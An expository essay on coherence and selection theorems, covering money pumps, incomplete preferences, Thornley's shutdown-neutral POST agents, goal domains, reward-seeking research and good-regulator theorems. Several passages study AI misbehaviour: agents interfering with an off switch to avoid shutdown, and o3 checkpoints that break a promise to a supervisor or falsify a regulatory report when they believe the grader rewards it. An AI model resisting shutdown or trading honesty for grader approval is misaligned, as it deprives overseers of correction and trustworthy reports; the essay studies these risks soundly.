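Another way to make coherence a non-trivial requirement is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that cares only about the state of the world at a final time, in a world without chance. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays put. Staying in state 1 is optimal only if state 1 is at least as valuable as state 2, and staying in state 2 is optimal only if the reverse holds. The same argument applies to every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. The proof needs no trader, and it still works if the policy is only within ε of optimal, in which case the values of any two states differ by at most about ε. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. If rewards can also depend on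 earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some rewards, as in Shah's construction.

The fruit example similarly assumed that the agent wants coins only for what they can buy. In the discussion under *Selection Theorems*, Shah gave such a resource as an example of the extra assumptions that coherence arguments need. Without such an assumption, paying to go in a circle may be sensible, as in Grace's example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Capital is a natural candidate for this resource in firms, as food energy is in animals. An image classifier carries nothing over from one image to the next, so it has no such resource to lose to a money pump.

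Shah's objection is strongest against arguments that assume only that an agent is intelligent, and weaker against arguments that specify what a selection process rewards. For example, if a process ranks agents by their final wealth, the fruit trader loses to its rivals even if its trades maximize some utility function over histories.

### Changing preferences and internal state

Grace also describes a creature that thinks a red ball is worth fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its own preferences give it no reason to change, because "a red ball on Tuesday" can count as a different good. A trader could still sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones on Tuesday, buy the ball back for a little over ten on Wednesday, and gain almost five blue balls every week. Selection by number of balls would remove this creature, even though it is coherent by its own standards. Whether changing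 preferences are wasteful depends on the standard we use, which could be the agent's preferences at each moment or what it has at the end.

Internal state causes a similar problem. Wentworth noted under *Selection Theorems* that humans and agents trained on games both have internal state, though many coherence arguments assume there is none. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by splitting New York into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia". But no journey leads directly from one of these states to the other, so the traveller never chooses between them and has no preference either way. Allowing for internal state therefore leads to incomplete preferences.

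### Committees that no one can pump

An agent that lacks a preference between two options either is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap, and a small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. In Thornley's contrasting example, a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. If it doesn't, the person has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Eventually picking one of the options does not remove the gap, since the pick may be arbitrary.

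*Why Subagents?* shows how an orderly system can have such gaps. Two people share a pizza, and both must agree to any swap. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's utility | Mushroom lover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Extra pepperoni | 2 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Pepperoni and mushroom | 1 | 1 |

They accept a swap only if neither loses and at least one gains. Every accepted swap raises the sum of the two utilities, so no series of swaps can bring them back to a pizza they have already had, and nobody can pump them. But no single utility function describes the pair. They refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni or for extra pepperoni, in either direction. If each refusal meant equal utility, pepperoni and extra pepperoni would also have equal utility, yet the pair will happily swap the first for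 the second. (Wentworth's version has no extra pepperoni. Without it, a function that rates pepperoni and mushroom equally would fit, provided the pair never swaps between equals.)

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, the number of separate scales needed to reproduce them, which is two in the pizza example. He had started from financial markets, where the distribution of wealth among traders is an internal state that the market as a whole cannot trade.

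Whether the committee is *undominated* depends on what counts as a loss. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes systems that nobody can drain of resources from systems that never pass up a sure gain. Suppose a committee has 5 peppers and 5 mushrooms, and each member cares about only one of the two. Someone offers it 1 pepper for 1 mushroom, and then 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper. Each trade would hurt one member, who vetoes it, so the committee keeps 5 of each. Nobody has drained it, but accepting both trades would have left it with 5 peppers and 6 mushrooms.

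### A set of utilities instead of one

Wentworth's result covers choices without chance. For lotteries with known probabilities, economists already had the corresponding theorem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the other standard axioms of expected utility and drop completeness. They prove that there is then a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

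p is at least as good as q ⇔ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

The result holds when the prizes form a compact metric space, which includes any finite set of prizes. The preferences also determine the set U, up to changes that affect no comparison. If U contains a single function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

If U consists of the two pizza lovers' utility functions, an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom gives each member an expected utility of one half, as does an even chance of plain or pepperoni-and-mushroom. The committee is therefore indifferent between these two lotteries, although it has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds that the usual continuity condition is sufficient for such a representation when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but not when the dimension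 is uncountable.

Defining a goal's type as a set of utility functions is looser than defining it as a single function, but still precise. This definition doesn't determine what the agent does when the functions disagree. It also takes probabilities as given. Wentworth hoped for a theorem that would derive each member's beliefs as well, but he left that problem open.

### The money pump for completeness

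In 1997 Ruth Chang suggested a money pump, which Gustafsson later developed, for the case where the functions disagree. An agent with the egg and a dollar can keep them or exchange them for the wedding album. If it takes the album, it can then keep the album or exchange it for the egg alone. It has a gap between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so neither exchange goes against its preferences. An agent that makes both exchanges loses a dollar and gains nothing. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap will make both exchanges a quarter of the time.

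Thornley objects that the agent need not make both exchanges. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. So after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album.

He also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If the rule forbids B, the agent prefers A to B. The rule would force a choice against the agent's preferences only if the agent also preferred B to C. By transitivity, it would then prefer A to C, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

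To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must remember what it has turned down. Its choice between the album and the egg depends on its earlier choices, so it violates both completeness and the premise that internal state doesn't affect choice. Gustafsson considers it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. That may be right as a standard for people, but selection penalises only poor results. A process that removes agents which pay a dollar for nothing could leave agents with complete preferences, agents that follow the rule, or a mixture of the two.

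### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth has since changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, David rates mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizza at 1, 2 and 3, while John rates them at 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

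To simplify, suppose half the time the two have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

| | Pizza they end up with | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom or anchovy, equally often | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | Anchovy or pepperoni, equally often | 2.5 | 2 |

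Both gain from the contract. But if the second situation is three times as common as the first, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, anchovy is as common as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

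The general argument concerns any three options A, B and C where the system prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of the other two. If such options exist, a randomised contract of this kind improves the results. If none exist, a single utility function already fits the preferences, as it did for the pizza lovers without the extra pepperoni. Only systems with a single utility function would therefore have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof. They assume that the system's members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, that the members agree on how likely each offer is, and that bargaining does not break down. The mismatch in foresight matters less under selection, because evolution or training could complete the preferences of a system that never looks ahead.

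The two arguments use different standards, so this doesn't contradict Thornley's proof. His rule protects an agent that knows which offers are coming, but David and John don't know. If they refuse every offer, they obey the rule, because they never choose anything worse than what they turned down, but they do worse on average than they could.

The complete class theorem applies to the stricter standard if we replace the farmer's wet and dry years with the members of a finite committee. It then implies that a policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities if no other policy helps one member without hurting another. With equal weights, David and John should accept both swaps. A process that scores whole policies on their average results, with a score that rises with each member's utility, would therefore push a committee towards a single utility function, but a process that penalises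 only guaranteed losses would not.

### Incomplete preferences by design

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI agents safer. An agent with a goal may resist being shut down because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. An agent with complete preferences could be neutral about when it is shut down only if it considered early and late shutdown exactly equally good. Any small improvement to either would give it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it.

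In 2024 Thornley proposed training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and he developed the proposal further in 2025. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers one option to another if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference between them if it picks at random. A POST agent would choose at random between a short trajectory that earns its user $10 and a long one that earns $20, and would still do so if the long one earned $2,000.

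From POST and some further conditions, Thornley derives a principle called Neutrality+. Under this principle, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down. For example, an agent that values money wouldn't spend $2 only to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if shut down late |
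|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 50% | $10 | $20 |
| Interfere with it | 10% | $8 | $18 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings interferes with the switch, because doing so raises its expected earnings from $15 to $17. A neutral agent considers only that interfering costs $2 whether shutdown comes early or late, so it leaves the switch alone. It can still be useful because it has preferences between outcomes of the same length.

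Ordinary training would not reliably produce such an agent. When an agent can always observe the full state of its environment, some optimal policy is deterministic, and an agent trained to follow that policy would have complete preferences in Thornley's sense. Thornley therefore designed a training method to select for incomplete preferences. It lowers the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly and prevents the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before, so the agent can vary them only by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this worked well for simple reinforcement-learning agents.

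Wentworth and Lorell think their argument threatens plans of this kind. Thornley replies that an agent can stick to a plan, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. This reply addresses guaranteed losses but not average gains. Under a contract like David and John's, the agent would sometimes swap an unprofitable long trajectory for a short one, and sometimes swap a short one for a profitable long one, in proportions that leave the overall frequency of early shutdown unchanged. Average earnings on long trajectories would rise, but in some cases the agent would be avoiding shutdown.

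## What a selected goal is about

A utility function has a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. Shah could describe any policy as maximising utility because his utility function rewards the policy's own actions. A function that can score only the final state of the world leaves far less freedom to do this. So even if a selected system acts as if it had a utility function, we still need to identify that function's domain.

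### Six goals for one robot

Suppose a robot looks after a fern for thirty days while the owner is away. It can water the fern, order a replacement or move the soil moisture sensor, and it spends no more effort than its goal requires. In each row below, the robot has the same abilities and makes the same predictions, and only the domain of its utility function changes.

| Domain | What the robot values | What it does |
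|---|---|---|
| Bet outcomes | Winning $10 from a neighbour if the fern looks green on day 20 | Waters until day 20, then stops |
| Final world states | A healthy fern in the pot on day 30 | Lets the fern die and puts in a new one on day 29 |
| Trajectories | Every day on which the fern is healthy | Waters throughout the month |
| Observations | Readings of moist soil | Puts the sensor in a glass of water |
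| Its own actions | Pouring a cup of water each morning | Goes on pouring after the fern has drowned |
| A latent variable in its world model | The health of this fern | Waters when the model predicts that the fern needs it |

A latent variable is a quantity that no sensor measures directly, so the model must infer it from other evidence. The last robot gains nothing from the glass of water, because its model predicts that the fern will dry out whatever the sensor reads. But its goal depends on the quality of the model. If the model defines health as having green leaves, dyeing the leaves would achieve the goal just as well. A robot that valued its own future *estimate* of the fern's health could raise that estimate by damaging whatever produces it.

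Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) classifies goals of this sort, assuming a sharp ("Cartesian") boundary between the agent and its environment. It separates consequential components, which depend on the consequences of the agent's action, from structural components, which depend on how the agent itself works. Most goals in the table are consequential. A robot that aimed to decide as its owner would, whatever then happened to the fern, would have a structural goal. The distinction matters for safety because a robot with a consequential goal about the fern has some reason to stop anyone from switching it off before day 30, whereas interfering with the switch would not make the other robot's decisions any more like its owner's.

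The domain also affects how often an agent is indifferent. One commenter on *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggested that a complex utility function over observations or actions would probably give every trajectory a different value, whereas a simple one over world states would not. The robot in the second row, for example, values thirty days of care and a last-minute replacement equally, so its preference for saving effort determines which it chooses.

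### Goals that nobody can bet on

The coherence theorems support only the first row. In a Dutch book argument, the agent reveals its attitudes through the bets it accepts and refuses, so those attitudes apply to outcomes on which somebody can offer a bet. Wentworth complained that economists and AI researchers cite such theorems and then write down utility functions over entire states of the world, which the agent often can't observe or bet on. He objected that the theorems are a poor fit for realistic agents. He did not think the wider domain was a mistake, because human values seem to him to be about latent variables in people's world models, and we could not turn those variables into direct bets even in principle.

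A bet on whether the fern is flourishing needs a test that both sides accept, such as the neighbour's report that the leaves are green. The robot's choices then show how it ranks the test's results. If the neighbour never makes a mistake, the same choices fit a robot that cares about the fern and one that cares about the report.

Edouard Harris objected that we can still model an agent as choosing between lotteries over world states, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in those lotteries have to come from outside the theorem, so they need not be the agent's own. Harris then considered using symmetry to derive them, giving equal probability to outcomes that the agent has no reason to distinguish. He recognised that the symmetries depend on the particular problem and can't be derived from a coherence theorem. Using lotteries therefore lets us define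 utilities over a wider domain, but only if we assume the agent's beliefs.

### Utility as description length

Wentworth expected better theorems to exist, and he thought one known result already had the right kind of input for human goals. It shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length. A good binary code gives an outcome of probability m(x) a description of about −log₂ m(x) bits, so probable outcomes get short descriptions. For a utility function u over finitely many outcomes, define

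m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes

The description of x then has length log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is a constant,

expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility

and whatever raises one side's expected utility lowers the expected length by the same amount. Suppose the fern can end up healthy, wilting or dead, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. Then Z = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

| Outcome | Utility | Weight m | Description length |
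|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Wilting | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Dead | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

If daily watering leaves the fern healthy or wilting with equal probability, its expected utility is 1.5 and its expected length is 1.31 bits. If one heavy soaking leaves the fern healthy 60% of the time and dead otherwise, its expected utility is 1.2 and its expected length is 1.61 bits. Daily watering has the higher expected utility and the shorter expected length, and the two numbers add up to 2.81 for each option.

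A guaranteed healthy fern takes 0.81 bits to encode, while outcomes in the proportions 4:2:1 would take 1.38 bits on average, so the robot prefers the guaranteed healthy fern. The weights are therefore not a target for the robot to match. They also aren't its beliefs, although they look like probabilities.

This is only a change of notation. Taking logarithms of the weights recovers the utilities, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The translation works for any utility function over finitely many outcomes, including one that rewards twitching, so it doesn't rule out any goal. The code also isn't unique, since utilities of 4, 2 and 0 express the same preferences but give weights of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21.

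The notation lets us write a goal as a probabilistic model, which can contain latent variables. A selection theorem might build on this by proving that training favours goals with simple models, but the equivalence doesn't help prove that claim about training.

### Two goals with the same reward

An obstacle to any theorem about which goals training favours is that different goals can produce the same behaviour.

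1. Reward depends on what a system does in training.
2. Suppose two goals recommend the same action in every situation that arises in training.
3. Systems that pursue those goals competently then behave identically and earn the same reward.
4. Reward alone therefore cannot favour one goal over the other.

A robot that values a healthy fern and one that values moist readings from a soil sensor will both water the soil if training never gives them a glass of water to put the sensor in. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a real case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

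The argument is sound, but its conclusion is only about reward. One of the goals may be closer to what the network does before training, or easier for training to find. These factors can determine which goal training selects, so a selection theorem about goals would need a premise about them.

Developers can also add situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, for example by moving the coin. This remedy is much less effective against the goal of doing whatever the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewards. A model with this goal behaves as intended when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and when the grader makes a mistake, it gets more reward than a model that follows the developers' intentions. A model can lose reward by misjudging what the grader will reward, but as Højmark and colleagues note, further training usually reduces such errors.

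A model that cares about its own success in training could have any of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists high reward on the current task, strong reinforcement of each individual action, and being deployed regardless of reward. All are simple goals that work throughout training, so even if we ruled out the intended goal, we couldn't predict which of these a model had.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

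Højmark and colleagues separated the goals by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, that described the graders' preferences as established facts. Writing the preferences into the prompt works poorly, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

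One invented preference concerned two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a "comprehension" and a loop. If a model learned only that the grader rewards comprehensions and then wrote more of them, it might simply have inferred that users like them too. So one copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

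grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

A model that always sides with the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with users scores −100.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. They used three coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of habit, pair of parties and direction of preference. For the main comparison they converted the rates to log-odds, so that already very common or very rare habits would not hide an effect. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader.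 The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer exercises in a realistic programming environment.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

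| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the late checkpoint had become more honest.

These behavioural measurements show that the late checkpoint's honesty depends heavily on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show which goal explains this dependence. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also cite evidence about mechanism from Anthropic, which found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour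 and lowered its reward in training.

Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program that spins a boat in circles, hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a coding test but holds back because a grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking. The two may occur together. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, gave 15 points against 2.

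The method also partly failed when Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, each trained to please a different known party. It correctly identified the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. A bias toward the grader would affect early and late checkpoints alike, so it is a bigger problem for judging how reward-seeking one model is than for judging whether the o3 run increased reward-seeking.

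It is uncertain whether other training runs have the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the effect did not replicate. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training method many times, so they had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The warning is fair, but it makes the Olmo result hard to interpret and the method hard to refute.

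### How a trait spreads during training

To explain why reward-seeking grew, we need an account of how training changes the frequency of a trait. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give an informal one in their behavioural selection model, where the unit of selection is the cognitive pattern. They define this as a computation within the AI that influences its actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern might be as simple as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Its influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it, and selection can raise or lower that influence.

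Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation for the change in a trait. Let s be the amount of the trait in a given answer, and let T be the average of s over all the answers a model might give. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. Then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the answers themselves. Biologists call this decomposition the Price equation, with organisms in place of answers and reproductive success in place of ω.

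Consider two strategies, one that follows the developers' intentions and one that follows the grader. Initially the second produces 10% of answers. Suppose the grader rewards the intended answer on nine tasks in ten and a wrong answer on the tenth. The grader-following strategy then earns an average reward of 1 and the intended strategy earns 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each training step multiply a strategy's probability by its reward divided by the overall average, 0.91. The factors are 1.099 and 0.989, so

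Cov(ω, s) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.099 − 0.989) = 0.0099

and the grader-following share rises from 10% to about 11%. It passes one half after 21 steps. With a grader that never errs, the two factors are equal, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10% indefinitely, as the underdetermination argument requires.

Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the measured change.

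That match confirms that the terms add up, but the equation only explains a change that has already happened, because Soubki and colleagues calculate ω by comparing the model before and after each step. Predicting the change would require knowing ω in advance. The equation is also harder to apply to goals than to a trait like sycophancy. A sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it, so the second term is zero for that trait. But the same honest answer might come from a wish to be honest at one checkpoint and from a belief about the grader at another. For goals, the second term can therefore be large, and calculating it requires a way to score motives.

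In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a separate framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that this effect depends on what a model learns in one environment carrying over to others. The commenter adds that reward-seeking might also spread because a model that reasons explicitly about reward may quickly find better ways to earn it.

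The o3 measurements are consistent with the toy model's prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run, which varied the amount of training but not the diversity of tasks. They expect reward-seeking to grow as developers scale up reinforcement learning, but this is an extrapolation from that run.

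## World models required for regulation

A robot can value a fern's health, rather than a sensor reading, only if it has a model that includes the fern's health. The oldest attempt to prove that good performance requires a model comes from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that regulating a system well requires modeling it, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment, but their proof supports a much weaker conclusion.

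### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system and has a fixed probability distribution. R is the regulator's output, which follows probabilities p(R | S), so the regulator in effect sees S exactly. The outcome Z is a fixed function of the two, Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible outcomes z

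Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a greenhouse has a heater and a fan, and cold, mild and hot nights are equally common. The temperature inside depends on the night and on what the regulator does.

| Night | Heater | Nothing | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

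A regulator that uses the heater on cold nights and the fan on hot ones always brings the greenhouse to 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. If it instead tosses a coin on cold nights to decide whether to use the heater or do nothing, the greenhouse ends up at 10 degrees one night in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

The proof generalises this comparison. If an optimal regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, shifting probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, contradicting the regulator's optimality. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. Several outputs may produce that outcome, and a regulator could choose among them at random without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby exclude this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator satisfies R = h(S)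 for some function h.

They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". In the greenhouse, h is one-to-one, so anyone who sees the fan running knows the night is hot. But the theorem doesn't require h to vary. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a constant function of the hole's location, so it models nothing.

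A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example of a thermostat that is optimal by this criterion because it reliably heats a room to 350°F.

A further problem is that the regulator sees S perfectly, so one that merely copies S to its output counts as a model of S. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) first removes this problem by giving the regulator only some data X that bear on S. The regulator also maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Its best output then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. The simplest optimal regulator responds identically to any two readings that imply the same posterior, so it behaves like one that computes the posterior and then discards the data.

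*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same result when the goal is to minimise entropy. This case is harder because the regulator's best output for one reading depends on its outputs for the others. The post notes that every version so far is a claim about the regulator's behaviour, and that the function may still be constant.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's main repair, often called the Gooder Regulator theorem, makes the regulator remember something before it knows what the information is for.

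1. The regulator receives data X, stores a summary M and loses access to X.
2. More data, Y, arrive and determine which task the regulator faces.
3. The regulator chooses its output R using only M and Y. How well it does depends on R, Y and the system's state S.

Suppose two readings x and x′ imply the same posterior. For any task, the regulator then faces the same problem after either reading, so its best response to every Y is the same. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that only one strategy is optimal. A memory that distinguished x from x′ would hold information the regulator never needs, so the smallest optimal memory stores the same value for both.

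Now suppose the posteriors differ. Wentworth assumes that the tasks are rich enough for at least one Y to call for different responses. A memory that merged x and x′ would produce the same response to that Y in both cases, and it would be wrong in at least one. The smallest optimal memory therefore satisfies

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

In other words, M is the posterior under some relabelling.

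For example, suppose a morning forecast implies rain the next day with probability 0.8 or 0.6, equally often. In the evening, someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Y is the ticket's price in dollars, which equals the probability of rain at which the bet breaks even.

| Price | Best response after 0.8 | Best response after 0.6 | Average loss from merging the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
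| 50 cents | Buy | Buy | 0 |
| 70 cents | Buy | Refuse | 5 cents |
| 90 cents | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

A ticket bought at 70 cents gains 10 cents on average after the first forecast and loses 10 cents after the second. A bettor who remembers which forecast it was buys only after the first and averages a gain of 5 cents. A bettor whose memory merges the forecasts has to follow the same rule after both, and averages zero whether that rule is to always buy, never buy or toss a coin.

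One bit is enough to distinguish the two forecasts, and it need not resemble the numbers 0.8 and 0.6. If forecasts could imply any whole percentage from 0 to 100, the memory would need 101 possible states, provided that some ticket price fell between each neighbouring pair. The memory also needs to hold only what the tasks depend on. If no ticket ever concerns the wind, the bettor can forget the wind forecast, because the tasks are not rich enough to penalise the omission.

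### Which assumption produces the model

A bettor that stores the forecast word for word also bets perfectly, but its memory is a copy of the data, not a posterior. If the bettor knew the price when the forecast arrived, it could store just "buy" or "refuse". The model therefore comes from having to compress the data before learning the task. Because the tasks vary and arrive later, the bettor can't merge readings that imply different posteriors. Limited storage makes it merge readings that imply the same one.

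A commenter on Wentworth's post took the theorem to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. Training resembles the theorem's set-up in one respect, since a network often has to process information before it knows what it will need. For instance, a language model may read a long document before the question about it. But an ordinary training loss doesn't penalize memory use. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a separate internal record for every earlier word, so nothing forces it to reduce the document to a minimal summary. A penalty on memory is more realistic for animals, whose brains use a lot of energy, although evolution is unlikely to reduce memory to the exact minimum.

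Wentworth called the bottleneck somewhat artificial and noted that the theorem has no explicit selection process. He thinks the theorem captures part of a broader argument for agency. A choice fixed during training has to suit every environment, whereas a trained system can wait and choose using data from the environment it is in. If the best choice varies in a way that can be inferred from those data, training should favour systems that wait.

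The theorem also requires perfect performance. If the price is 70 cents only one evening in a thousand, merging the forecasts costs an average of 0.005 cents per evening, which training might never correct. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove an approximate version of the step about different posteriors. They consider an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose two of them require incompatible actions in the same state, the agent reaches that state with probability at least ρ, and a wrong action there costs at least g. If the agent's average shortfall is at most ε in each environment, then, leaving aside the discounting of later rewards,

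distance between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρ × g)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the bettor sees the 70-cent price half the time and falls short by at most 1 cent on average after either forecast. A mistake at that price costs 10 cents, so the distance is at least 0.6. Someone who saw only the bettor's memory could guess the forecast correctly at least 80% of the time. This result does not require a limit on storage, but it shows only that the memory distinguishes the cases, not that it amounts to a posterior.

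The Gooder Regulator theorem supports a structural claim, but Wentworth assumes part of the structure, a separate memory, and proves what that memory must contain. If the prices vary finely enough, the theorem's conditions also support a recoverability claim, because the price at which the bettor stops buying reveals the probability of rain. But M is only part of a world model, because a world model has to predict how the environment responds to actions. M covers how likely each state is. Any knowledge of what actions do is in the rule that turns M and Y into R, and the theorem doesn't determine how that rule works.

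### Controllers that copy a disturbance

Control engineers have a theorem about the rule itself. The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham established for linear systems in 1976, concerns controllers that cancel a disturbance completely. (In a linear system, doubling every input doubles every response.)

Suppose the greenhouse would be d degrees too cold without heating. The controller adds u degrees, which leaves an error e = d − u. A controller that sets u = 4e can't remove the error, because it heats only when there is one. If d is 10, the error settles at 2 degrees. Replacing 4 with a larger number shrinks the error but never eliminates it.

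Another controller stores a number w, adds half of the error to it every hour and sets u = w. If w starts at 0, the error is 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5, and keeps shrinking towards zero. The same controller works for any constant d. Once the error has gone, w stays constant, just as d does, so the controller contains a copy of the rule the disturbance follows. If the weather grows steadily colder, so that d rises by 1 every hour, this controller's error settles at 2 degrees. To remove that error, it needs another stored number that tracks the rate of cooling.

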